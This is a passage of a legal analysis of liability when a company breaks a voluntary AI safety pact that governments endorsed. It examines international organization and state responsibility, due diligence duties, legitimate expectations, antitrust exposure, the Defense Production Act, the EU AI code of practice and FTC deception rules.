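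Someone harmed by a model whose developer had filed a misleading report might still argue that the OECD owed the public some duty of care. The best comparison is with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. It had approved the quality system of a French manufacturer that was secretly filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that such a body had no general duty to inspect the implants. But if it had evidence that they might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to fulfill its duties under EU law. The court left it to national law to decide whether patients could claim damages.

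On balance, the comparison favors the OECD. EU law required an assessment to protect patients before the implants could go on sale. No law requires a company to appear on the OECD's list before it releases a model, and the OECD tells readers that it has not checked the reports. The pilot's rules on removal are less favorable to the OECD. An organization "may be delisted" if the OECD finds that it supplied inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The word "may" gives the OECD a choice, but if officials had proof that a report was false and still displayed the company's logo for a year, the disclaimer about not checking would no longer be a complete defense.

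Even then, a member of the public would need a national law that makes a body in the OECD's position liable, and a way around the immunity from suit that the OECD generally has in its members' courts. So running the scheme probably creates no enforceable duty to the public. Under its own rules, the OECD does owe its members a duty to properly do the work it has accepted, much as the ILO had to run the Bangladesh committee fairly when it took the chair. The G7 has no legal existence, so it cannot sue over bad monitoring, but its governments are all OECD members and can complain there.

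### Whether member states answer for the organization

If an organization breaks a duty, the injured party may seek redress from the governments that founded it, which usually have more money. Under Article 62 of the 2011 articles, a member state is responsible for the organization's wrongful act if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility.

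The International Law Commission's commentary, in a university copy titled *Progetto di articoli sulla responsabilità internazionale delle organizzazioni internazionali* (2011), explains that membership alone does not make a state responsible for an international organization's wrongful acts. It relies partly on litigation over the International Tin Council, which supported the price of tin until it ran out of money in October 1985. The same collapse ruined Malaysia Mining's subsidiary and led to the dispute over its comfort letter. The Tin Council's creditors sued its member states, and in the House of Lords, Lord Templeman found "no plausible evidence" of an international rule that made members liable for an organization's debts. The judges' remarks on international law were incidental because the creditors' claims rested on private contracts. However, the Institute of International Law,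 a body of leading scholars, took the same general position in 1995.

Acceptance can be express or implied and can come before or after the breach, but it must be directed at the injured party. A promise by members to the organization to cover its deficit may be only an internal financial arrangement. Article 40 requires members to help the organization pay reparation where the organization's rules oblige them to. This helps creditors but does not let them collect from members directly.

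Reliance is the less certain ground for holding members responsible. The commentary's example is a dispute between the British manufacturer Westland Helicopters and an arms organization founded by four Arab states. In 1991 the arbitrators found that the members, by their "constant support," had invited outsiders to trust the organization's ability to meet its commitments. Such a claim may be stronger when an organization has few members. Reliance may also be easier to establish than the kind of estoppel that Bolivia failed to prove against Chile, because members need not have intended to bind themselves. But the outsider must have relied on the members to take responsibility in the organization's place, and according to the commentary, such reliance is not presumed. Under either ground, a member's responsibility is presumed to be secondary, and only members that accepted it or caused the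 reliance bear it.

These rules apply only if the organization acted wrongfully, so a state that voted for a lawful resolution bears no responsibility under Article 62. Voting in accordance with an organization's rules also does not normally count as assisting its wrongful acts. Article 61, on evasion, is stricter. A state that has promised to prevent unaudited training cannot avoid responsibility by having an organization it belongs to license the training. The Commission acknowledged that practice on organizations is limited, so these articles carry less authority than its articles on states.

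### Organization O after the breach

O is a legal person, and its assembly is presumably entitled to adopt resolutions about AI. A and B's claim against O therefore avoids the problems that would defeat a claim against the G7. It fails because O only endorsed the pact. O did not promise to audit C or to pay if C went ahead. Under Article 9, O could have been responsible for C's conduct if it had adopted that conduct as its own, but O approved only the promise that C later broke.

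Suppose the assembly had added that O's secretariat "shall publish each auditor's report within 30 days". If O's founding treaty makes such instructions binding, the secretariat would have to obey, and O could be in breach of its duties to its members if the secretariat didn't. A and B would not automatically have a claim. If the treaty also let the assembly bind members, and the resolution required each member to stop unaudited runs, a member that allowed C's run on its territory would breach its own duty.

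Article 62 would become relevant if O owed money. Suppose O has 40 members and agrees by treaty to pay State X $60 million for an audit office. Before X signs, two of the members write to X that they will cover any shortfall. O pays $15 million and defaults on the rest. X can still claim the remaining $45 million from O or, if O cannot pay, from the two members that wrote the letters. The other 38 would owe X nothing directly, even if they had all voted for the resolution endorsing the pact.

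## When a state answers for what a company does

The claims against the backers so far depend on what the backers promised. A claimant could instead argue that C's training run was legally the act of a state. If State E promised to allow no unaudited runs on its territory, it breaks that promise by letting C go ahead, and the claimant doesn't have to show that E was involved in the run. But to treat the run as E's own act, the claimant has to connect E to what C did.

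The rules are in the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the International Court of Justice treats as largely a statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its own international obligations. C's promise in the pact is not an international obligation of any state. Even if C's run counted as E's act, E would have acted unlawfully only if it had its own duty not to carry out such a run.

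A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to a state. According to the Commission's official commentary, neither is the conduct of most state-owned companies. The commentary cites a case in which a tribunal declined to attribute an Iranian state oil company's seizure of property to Iran without proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct the seizure. However, a company acts for the state when it exercises public powers that the law has given it. For example, a private laboratory with legal authority to issue safety licenses acts for the state when it issues one, but not when it trains its own models.

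### Instructions and control

Under Article 8, a company's conduct counts as a state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Instructions are fairly easy to recognize, but control is harder, and the court has set a high threshold for it.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the United States had armed, trained and paid the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that even general control over a force so dependent on American help would not make the contras' abuses American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. The CIA had also given the contras a manual that encouraged abuses. The court found that this encouragement was itself unlawful but did not make the abuses American acts either.

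In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, asking whether a state had "overall control" of an armed group. This meant helping to plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. Bosnia relied on this test when it sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys in July 1995. In *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), the International Court of Justice rejected the test as too broad for deciding when a state is responsible. Bosnia had to show that Serbia had given instructions for, or had effective control over, the particular operations in which the killings occurred, and it could not. The court did find that Serbia had broken its own duty to try to prevent the genocide.

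Subsidizing C's chips and buying its models therefore does not make a government responsible for C's training run. The government would have to direct the run itself. The looser test would hardly help A and B, since the *Tadić* judges limited it to groups organized like armies. A state that gives a company lawful instructions is also not normally responsible if the company carries them out unlawfully. For example, if E hired C to build a model for its hospitals and told C to get an audit first, E would usually not be responsible for C's decision to skip the audit.

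Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly aiding a wrongful act only when another state commits that act. C is not a state, so E could supply all of C's electricity without breaching Article 16. The help might still breach another duty, as American support for the contras breached the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

### The embassy in Tehran

The leading case on approval after the fact began in October 1979, when the United States admitted the deposed shah of Iran. American diplomats in Tehran feared for their embassy, and Iran's foreign minister twice assured them that his government would protect it. On 1 November Iranian forces protected it from about 5,000 demonstrators. Three days later several hundred armed militants overran the compound, and the Iranian guards disappeared. The assault lasted about three hours, but the government sent no help in time despite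 repeated calls, and the militants took the staff hostage.

Iran's leader, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, reportedly telephoned his congratulations that evening. The next day the foreign minister announced that the action "enjoys the endorsement and support of the government". On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the embassy and most of the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the shah for trial and returned his property to Iran.

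The International Court of Justice (1980) decided *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* the following May, while at least 50 people were still captive and Iran was refusing to take part in the case. It considered the attack and the occupation separately. It did not attribute the attack to Iran, because there was too little evidence that any state body had instructed the militants to carry it out. Khomeini had urged students on 1 November to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the judges thought this too general to authorize seizing an embassy. His later congratulations did not change the attack's "initially independent and unofficial character".

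Iran was still responsible for its own failure to protect the embassy, because treaties on diplomatic and consular relations required it to do so. The International Court of Justice found that the Iranian authorities knew about this duty, knew that the embassy urgently needed help, had the means to provide it and completely failed to act. They had acted on other occasions. For example, when militants occupied an Iraqi consulate that same week, Khomeini told them to leave and the occupation ended.

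The occupation, unlike the attack, became Iran's act. Khomeini and other state authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it to pressure the United States. In the court's view, this made the militants agents of the Iranian state.

The judgment leaves some doubt about whether approval alone would have been enough, since Iran had also decided to keep the hostages. The *Tadić* judges read it broadly and thought a state could be responsible for a private act it had publicly endorsed afterwards. Two years later the Commission took a narrower view in Article 11, which applies only if, and to the extent that, a state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own". The commentary distinguishes this from "mere support or endorsement", because governments often approve of what others have done without meaning to accept responsibility for it. The narrower view fits the Tehran case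 better, because if public approval were enough, the foreign minister's statement of 5 November should have made the attack Iran's act as well.

A state can adopt conduct as its own without expressly saying so. In 1960 a group of Israelis seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, called them a "volunteer group" and neither admitted nor denied that her government was involved, but Israel put Eichmann on trial. The commentary suggests that Israel may have adopted the capture.

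### State E praises the run, then orders it

By welcoming the three-company pact, State E approved a promise not to train without an audit. C then trained without one, so E's statement cannot be an adoption of the breach. If anything, it is evidence that E wanted C to wait for the audit.

Suppose E changes its mind during C's 90-day run. On day 20, E's technology minister calls the run a triumph for the country. That is only approval, so the run is still C's act. On day 30, the president declares it a national project, tells regulators to leave it alone, and announces that it will continue until State R lifts its export controls on chips. This is much like what Iran did in November 1979, so from day 30 the run is probably E's act too. The first 29 days may also be attributed to E, because the commentary supports backdating an adoption that is unequivocal and unqualified.

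If E had instead ordered C to start before the auditor arrived, the run would have been E's act from the first day under Article 8. A license to train only permits the run, so the run remains C's act. Granting the license is still an act of E, though, and could itself breach a duty.

E is not a party to the pact, so neither the order nor the adoption would put it in breach of the pact. The result depends on what E owes to other states. If E had a treaty with X and Y under which "no party shall train" a model above the level without an audit, E would be in breach only if the run were attributed to it. If the treaty said that each party "shall prevent" such runs on its territory, E could be in breach even if the run were not attributed to it. With no treaty or binding promise, E could order the run and contradict its own endorsement without breaking either kind of duty, though it would still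 have whatever duties general international law imposes on every state.

### Duties that do not depend on an endorsement

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred that Albania must have known about them because Albania watched that coast closely. The court held that Albania should have warned the ships. A state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

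*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned companies more directly. Uruguay had authorized two foreign-owned pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The court held that Uruguay should have informed Argentina properly before authorizing them, but that Argentina had not proved Uruguay had failed in its duty to prevent pollution. That duty was one of due diligence, which required Uruguay to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and have the environmental effects assessed in advance.

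In July 2025 the court set out this standard in an advisory opinion on climate change. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, but it does not have to succeed. It must do more when the harm is more likely or more serious, and the court expects more of states with greater resources. States must seek the scientific information they need, and they cannot use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. The court also expects them to use readily available technology that can deal with a risk.

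Some governments had argued that they could not be responsible for greenhouse gases emitted by private companies. The International Court of Justice answered that the wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate, so the companies' conduct did not need to be attributed to the state. The opinion is not binding, but all 15 judges supported it, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes.

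It is uncertain whether the same reasoning covers AI, because the court was applying a duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and an AI model can do serious damage abroad without harming the environment. In 2001, the Commission drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. Their central duty, quoted in UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, is to take "all appropriate measures", but the articles cover only activities that may cause harm through their physical consequences. They would easily cover a laboratory that uses AI to make a dangerous pathogen, but not a training run whose product later helps criminals shut down a foreign bank.

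The wording in *Corfu Channel* is broader, and an advocate would start there. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Penelope Ridings asked whether the court has allowed for a general duty not to harm other states, or whether due diligence is only a standard for measuring compliance with particular duties. If it is only a standard, a claimant first has to find a duty that covers AI. Ridings is well placed to influence the answer because the International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025 and appointed her to lead the work (*Due diligence in international law*, 2025). Her first report appeared in March 2026. Another member, Oyarzábal (2026), called the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*. AI scholarship has not filled the gap. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms,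 Bounded Law*, finds that researchers have paid much more attention to preventing AI harm than to who should answer for it afterwards, especially across borders.

Even a general duty would do little for companies A and B, because they lost ground to a competitor and these cases are about other kinds of injury. The states that delayed their own AI rules have a similar problem unless C's model endangers them.

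### Human rights duties

Human rights law depends less on the kind of damage. States that have joined the main treaties must protect people's lives from private actors as well as from their own officials. The climate opinion lists regulating private actors among the measures this may require. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI. Human rights bodies have applied the duty to protect life to natural disasters and life-threatening diseases, so in the paper's view it should also apply to threats from machines.

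This argument is a good one for people inside the state that hosts C, although a court would probably let the government choose from a wide range of methods. It is weaker for people abroad, because most human rights treaties protect only those within a state's territory or jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has held that a state can be responsible for environmental damage to people in other countries if the activity began on its territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* says this clearly covers any threat to life, including AI. But in April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction in this way when six young people in Portugal sued 32 other states over climate change. The International Court of Justice did not settle the point in 2025. Someone in State R whom C's model injures might therefore have a human rights claim against the host state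 if that state is in the Americas, but not if it is in Europe.

Like due diligence, these duties fall mainly on the state where C trains its model, or on another state with authority over C.

### Endorsement as evidence of what a state knew

An endorsement could still affect a due diligence claim against a state with authority over C. The argument goes like this:

1. The endorsed text describes a severe risk and precautions that companies are able to take.
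2. What due diligence requires depends partly on what the state knew, or should have known, and on what it could do.
3. By endorsing the text, the state showed that it knew about the risk and considered the precautions feasible.
4. A court should therefore judge it more strictly than a state that endorsed nothing.

The first premise is true of the main AI commitments, since the Seoul text and the White House Accord both address severe risks and set out steps companies can take against them. A government that endorsed either text could not easily tell a court that it was unaware of those risks.

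The second premise comes from the cases. In the Tehran case, Iran's knowledge and means were central to the finding that it had failed to protect the embassy, and the court noted that it had failed despite its earlier assurances. According to the climate opinion, non-binding standards can help determine what due diligence requires. An audit rule in a voluntary pact could therefore become part of the standard for judging a state's conduct, but one pact among three companies would not be enough.

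The third premise claims a little too much, because an endorsement is good evidence that a government knew of a risk but weaker evidence that it could have acted on it. A ministry may lack the inspectors or the legal power to make companies arrange audits, even if the companies are able to do so. The ministers' statement at Seoul is better evidence of a government's ability to act than the announcement of the companies' commitments, because the ministers recognized their own role in managing frontier AI risks within their jurisdictions.

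One objection is that governments would have known about the risks anyway. Several run their own AI testing institutes, and warnings about advanced AI are public. The court also said in 2025 that whether a risk of significant harm exists should be determined objectively. A state with the same laboratories and information therefore owes the same care whether or not it endorsed any commitments.

This objection defeats the fourth step as stated, but a more modest version survives. The endorsement makes it easier to prove that the state fell below the standard, though it does not raise the standard itself. Britain had to rely on circumstantial evidence to show that Albania knew about the mines, and its case would have been much simpler if Albania had signed a statement about mines in the channel a month earlier. An endorsement can also show that a government knew of a risk by a certain date.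 The effect will be small where there is plenty of other evidence, as there would be against the United States or Britain, and larger for a government that has published little about AI.

The other objection is that using endorsements in this way would discourage governments from making them. In American courts, if a shop fixes its stairs after a customer falls, the customer cannot use the repair to prove negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. International courts have no such rule and are generally free to weigh whatever evidence the parties submit. A cautious legal adviser might well tell a minister to praise a pact's "spirit of cooperation" and leave out its description of the danger.

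But a government would gain less from silence than this suggests. Due diligence requires states to seek out information about serious risks, so a state cannot protect itself by avoiding documents that describe them. Endorsing a commitment can also help a state. If E brought the companies together, pressed them to accept audits and followed up on the results, it could cite this as part of its effort to prevent harm. If the risk looked remote, relying on a voluntary pact for a time might even have been reasonable.

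That defense becomes much weaker once C openly breaks the pact. E then knows that the precaution it relied on has failed, and it may still have weeks to inspect the data center or stop the run. If E does nothing, and criminals later use C's model to cause $300 million of damage to hospitals in State R, R can cite both the endorsement and the inaction.

R would still need to identify a duty that covers this kind of harm. To recover the money, it would also have to prove a sufficiently direct and certain link between E's failure and the damage. Bosnia won its claim that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide but received no compensation, because it could not show that action by Serbia would have averted the killings. R would face the same difficulty if an audit would have missed the flaw, or if the criminals could have used another company's model.

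## What an endorsement can do in domestic law

Companies and individuals cannot bring a case at the International Court of Justice, but they can sue in national courts, where an endorsement of an AI pact could come up in several ways. A company that kept the pact might sue the government that had encouraged it to sign. A customer might sue the companies that signed for agreeing to hold back their products, and the companies might reply that the government had approved. Someone hurt by a model that nobody had audited might sue everyone involved.

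### A company that relied on a government's backing

English public law protects legitimate expectations, as arbitrators do under some investment treaties. If a public body makes a promise that is "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a court may hold the body to it. In 1993 a health authority in Devon persuaded Pamela Coughlan and several other severely disabled patients to move into a new home, Mardon House, by promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 that this was an abuse of power, because the authority had made the promise to a few people about something that mattered greatly to them, and no public interest was strong enough to justify breaking it.

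Governments have more freedom to depart from a promise when it concerns high policy. British ministers promised a public inquiry into the murder of Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor whom loyalist paramilitaries shot in 1989, but in 2011 the government chose a review by a single lawyer instead. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that the promise was unequivocal but held that the government could depart from it in good faith and for genuine political reasons. A government that changed its mind about AI audits would probably make the same argument.

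The remedy is also limited, because an English court normally cancels the decision that broke the expectation and does not award damages. If State E worked under these rules and had only welcomed the three-company pact, A and B would have no promise to enforce. If its technology ministry had written to all three companies that it would license only audited models, and had then licensed C's unaudited model, A and B might persuade a judge to cancel C's license, but they would not recover the $700 million that waiting had cost them.

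EU courts protect expectations based on precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorized source, and they can award compensation. In 1979 a Dutch farmer named Mulder agreed to stop selling milk for five years in return for a payment from the European Community, which wanted to reduce a surplus. Before the five years ended, the Community introduced milk quotas based on each farmer's recent deliveries. Mulder had made none, so he got no quota. The Court of Justice held in 1988 that if the Community had encouraged a farmer to stop for a limited time, the farmer could expect not to be penalized later for stopping. In 1992 the Court held the Community liable for the losses of farmers like Mulder who had received no quota.

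Like Mulder, A and B held back with official encouragement and lost ground as a result. But the Community set the terms of Mulder's pause, paid him for it, and then made the rule that kept him out of the market, whereas A and B lost ground because of C. They would be closer to Mulder's position if E later licensed only companies that had trained a large model in the past year.

American judges are far less willing to hold the government to what its officials say. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with impaired eyesight, received a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. When he had a chance to work overtime, he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. The office answered using a rule that Congress had already replaced and gave him an out-of-date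 form. He earned $19,936 in 1986, over the limit then in force, and lost six months of benefits worth $3,993.

The judges refused to make the government pay because the Constitution's Appropriations Clause allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress, and the pension law excluded Richmond. If officials' mistakes could create a right to payment, the executive could spend money against Congress's wishes by giving people wrong advice. The judges also thought that liability would lead agencies to give the public less information. They did not decide whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in a case that did not involve money, but noted that they had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that they had reviewed.

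Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought the Appropriations Clause was irrelevant, since Congress had already funded the pensions and the dispute was only about the program's rules. Even his view would not help an AI company that had relied on the White House Accord, because the company would lack the funded program and the specific advice about its own case that Richmond had.

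The American government does have to honor real contracts. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, the buyers could count an accounting item called supervisory goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Congress sharply restricted this in 1989, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the government was liable for breach of contract. According to the main opinion, the regulators had agreed that the government would bear the cost if Congress changed the law, though they had not promised that Congress wouldn't change it.

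An AI company would need a similar bargain, made by an official with authority to enter into contracts. For example, an agency could agree to buy $200 million of computing time from the company if it postponed a training run, and to pay compensation if a later law stopped the purchase. The Accord includes no such bargain with the companies.

### Whether a minister can guarantee public money

The earlier calculation of what State G might owe assumed that its foreign minister could commit public money, but in many countries a minister cannot do so alone. *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a Congressional Research Service report, concludes from the American cases that executive officials cannot use their powers, even indirectly, to compel payments that Congress has not funded. An official who knowingly spends more than Congress has provided commits a federal crime. When the Carter administration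 wanted to guarantee up to $1.5 billion in loans to the carmaker Chrysler in 1979, it asked Congress to pass a law.

Parliamentary systems tend to control a government's payments more strictly than its promises. In 1934 the High Court of Australia held New South Wales to a contract for newspaper advertisements that a new government had refused to honor. The judges explained that a government can make a binding contract before parliament votes the money, although it cannot pay until parliament does. A and B might therefore win a judgment against G and still have to wait for its parliament to approve the payment. If G had given the guarantee to State W in a treaty, G's budget rules would be a much weaker excuse for not paying, since a state generally cannot rely on its own law to escape an international duty.

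### When the pact itself restricts competition

A and B complain that C broke the pact, but C's customers might object to the pact itself. The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to cut output. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm expects a court to treat a joint promise to slow down very differently from a joint investment in safety research that lets each company set its own timetable.

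The companies' lawyers would describe the three-company pact as a safety check, because each company can train as large a model as it likes once an auditor has reported. A customer's lawyers would instead call it an agreement between three rivals to delay their products.

Good intentions are not a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that members could not discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that companies cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. However, Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports the view of David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition.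 He also argues that the law protects restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. This second argument seems stronger for an audit requirement, which has a definite safety task and ends when the auditor reports, than for a general slowdown.

If a court found the pact unlawful, the companies would want to cite the governments' endorsement in their defense. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) makes that very difficult. In the mid-1930s, major oil companies agreed to buy surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it from lowering prices in the Midwest, and they divided the sellers among themselves. At their criminal trial, they argued that federal officials had known about the program and encouraged it.

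Congress had offered industries an exemption from the Sherman Act. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, companies could draw up a code for their industry and submit it to the president for approval. The oil companies had not obtained this approval for their buying program. The U.S. Supreme Court held that knowledge, acquiescence or tacit approval by government employees was no substitute, whether or not the program served the act's general aims. Even an approved program would have become unlawful if the companies had continued it after the act expired. The Court restored the convictions.

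The president's approval mattered in the 1930s because a statute gave it legal effect. No statute does that for the White House Accord, so Trump's signature lacks that effect, even though it is express approval by the president himself rather than tacit approval by his staff. When President Biden secured the 2023 commitments, Ee and O'Brien suggested in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that White House endorsement of information sharing might help allay antitrust worries. Such an endorsement may well make a federal prosecution less likely, but customers, competitors and state attorneys general can also sue.

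A defendant can sometimes use an official assurance as a defense against the government that gave it. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that a chemical company accused of polluting a river without a permit could try to show that federal regulations had misled it into thinking it did not need one. An AI company could try the same defense if the Justice Department prosecuted it for something the department had told it was lawful. The Accord does not declare any form of cooperation lawful.

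A group of subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, eleven days before the Accord was signed (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). They claim that the companies agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for coordination and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. They argue that this makes their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026) or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

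Public replies to an essay may not be enough to prove an agreement. The regular meetings that the companies promised in the Accord could give later plaintiffs more evidence. A meeting about how to test models for dangerous capabilities would carry much less risk than one about when to release them.

### Guidance and exemptions in 2026

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the industry's request to Congress and regulators as a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, did not think his company needed a waiver to talk about safety with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

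Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together, though he was giving his personal opinion. The Justice Department was more encouraging. Stanley Woodward, the head of its antitrust division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and the department was considering guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A possible model is the two agencies' 2014 statement that companies can usually share technical information about cyber threats, but it does not cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates.

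The general guidance also has a gap. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry on replacing them in February 2026, but had not replaced them when aicentral wrote *The “Safety” Cartel*. Most of the specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One objected to letting agencies trade off competition against safety, because they would then have to consider many other social goals.

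Guidance helps a company more than a ceremony does, because it describes the conduct that the agency will tolerate. But according to Mondaq, the guidance governs only the agency's own enforcement. A court hearing the subscribers' case could find the guidance persuasive and still rule against the companies.

### A government's own breach of EU competition law

EU competition law can also punish agreements about quality. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required, as Clubic recounts. That agreement limited how clean the cars would be, whereas an AI pact that requires at least one audit sets a minimum, as long as it leaves each company free to do more.

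The Court of Justice has held that an EU member state itself breaches the EU treaties if it requires or encourages companies to make agreements that violate competition law, or reinforces the effects of such agreements. If State W is a member and urged A, B and C to sign a pact that turns out to violate competition law, W could therefore be in breach. But the cases mostly concern laws and regulations, so applying the rule to a speech or a witness signature would be a considerable extension. Even if a court took that step, W would have to stop supporting the pact but would not have to make C comply with it.

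### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Congress has given one kind of official backing the effect that the oil companies wanted. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president, or an agency to which he has delegated the power, can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" between competitors to help provide for the national defense. The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. In outline, the sponsor has to follow these steps:

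1. It finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparedness for it.
2. It issues rules for developing and carrying out such agreements, after consulting the attorney general and the chair of the FTC.
3. It announces the drafting meetings in advance, has an official chair them and keeps a full transcript.
4. It certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
5. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chair, finds in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose.

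Companies that then act within the agreement have a defense to civil and criminal antitrust claims. They must prove they followed the rules, and the defense fails if their purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let competing companies coordinate supplies of masks, drugs and other medical goods during the pandemic.

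Meeting over lunch at the White House does not satisfy any of the act's steps. A pact to test models before they can threaten hospitals or power grids might fit within the act. A general slowdown would be harder to justify under the fifth step, because the attorney general would have to explain why audits alone were not enough.

Under this procedure, the sponsoring agency acquires legal duties to run the process and protect competition, and a company could lose its defense if the agency neglected them. The agency does not guarantee that the companies will keep their commitments. If C left a voluntary agreement and trained its model, A and B could not use the act to make the agency pay for their losses.

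### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act gives legal effect to a voluntary code in a different way. The act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds stricter duties for models that pose systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a code of practice showing how to comply, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in early August. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine providers followed a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

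Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. All of them have the same duties under the act, but signatories may rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must show this by other adequate means. Following the code is evidence of compliance, but it is not conclusive. Under the act, only following formal European technical standards creates a legal presumption of compliance.

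The Commission assessed the code as adequate rather than merely welcoming it, and signatories can hold the Commission to some consequences of that assessment. The act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission must hear the company first, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the general law on legitimate expectations and equal treatment, the Commission cannot depart from its published enforcement policy without good reason. For instance, it announced that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. If the Commission had later tried to punish a signatory for such a delay, the signatory could have relied on that statement, but the statement does not excuse a failure in late 2026.

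Suppose A uses a testing method that the safety chapter expressly allows. If the Commission fined A €40 million for this without first revising the code or warning anyone, A would have a strong case for cancelling the fine. It would have a weaker case against an order to improve its tests in future, because the Commission's assurances cannot override the act. If A had skipped the tests altogether, its signature would not protect it.

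The Commission does not owe signatories a guarantee that their competitors will follow the code. If C signed the safety chapter and ignored it while its competitors A and B complied, the Commission could investigate C and fine it for breaching the act. The fine would go to the public budget, and A and B would receive nothing for having complied.

### Members of the public harmed by a breach

For someone harmed by C's unaudited model, the most promising claims are against C, especially if C gave the public false information. The FTC treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and matters to the consumer's decision (Mondaq, *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, 2026). Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency has pulled back from policing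 what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it. On 30 September 2026, one day after the signing of the Accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating AI companies (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the probe covers unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

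Breaking a promise does not necessarily make it deceptive. If C intended to wait for an audit when it signed the pact, its signature did not mislead anyone at the time. A deception claim would be stronger against a statement on C's website, still there after the training run, that an independent auditor examines every model first, because that statement would be false when a customer read it.

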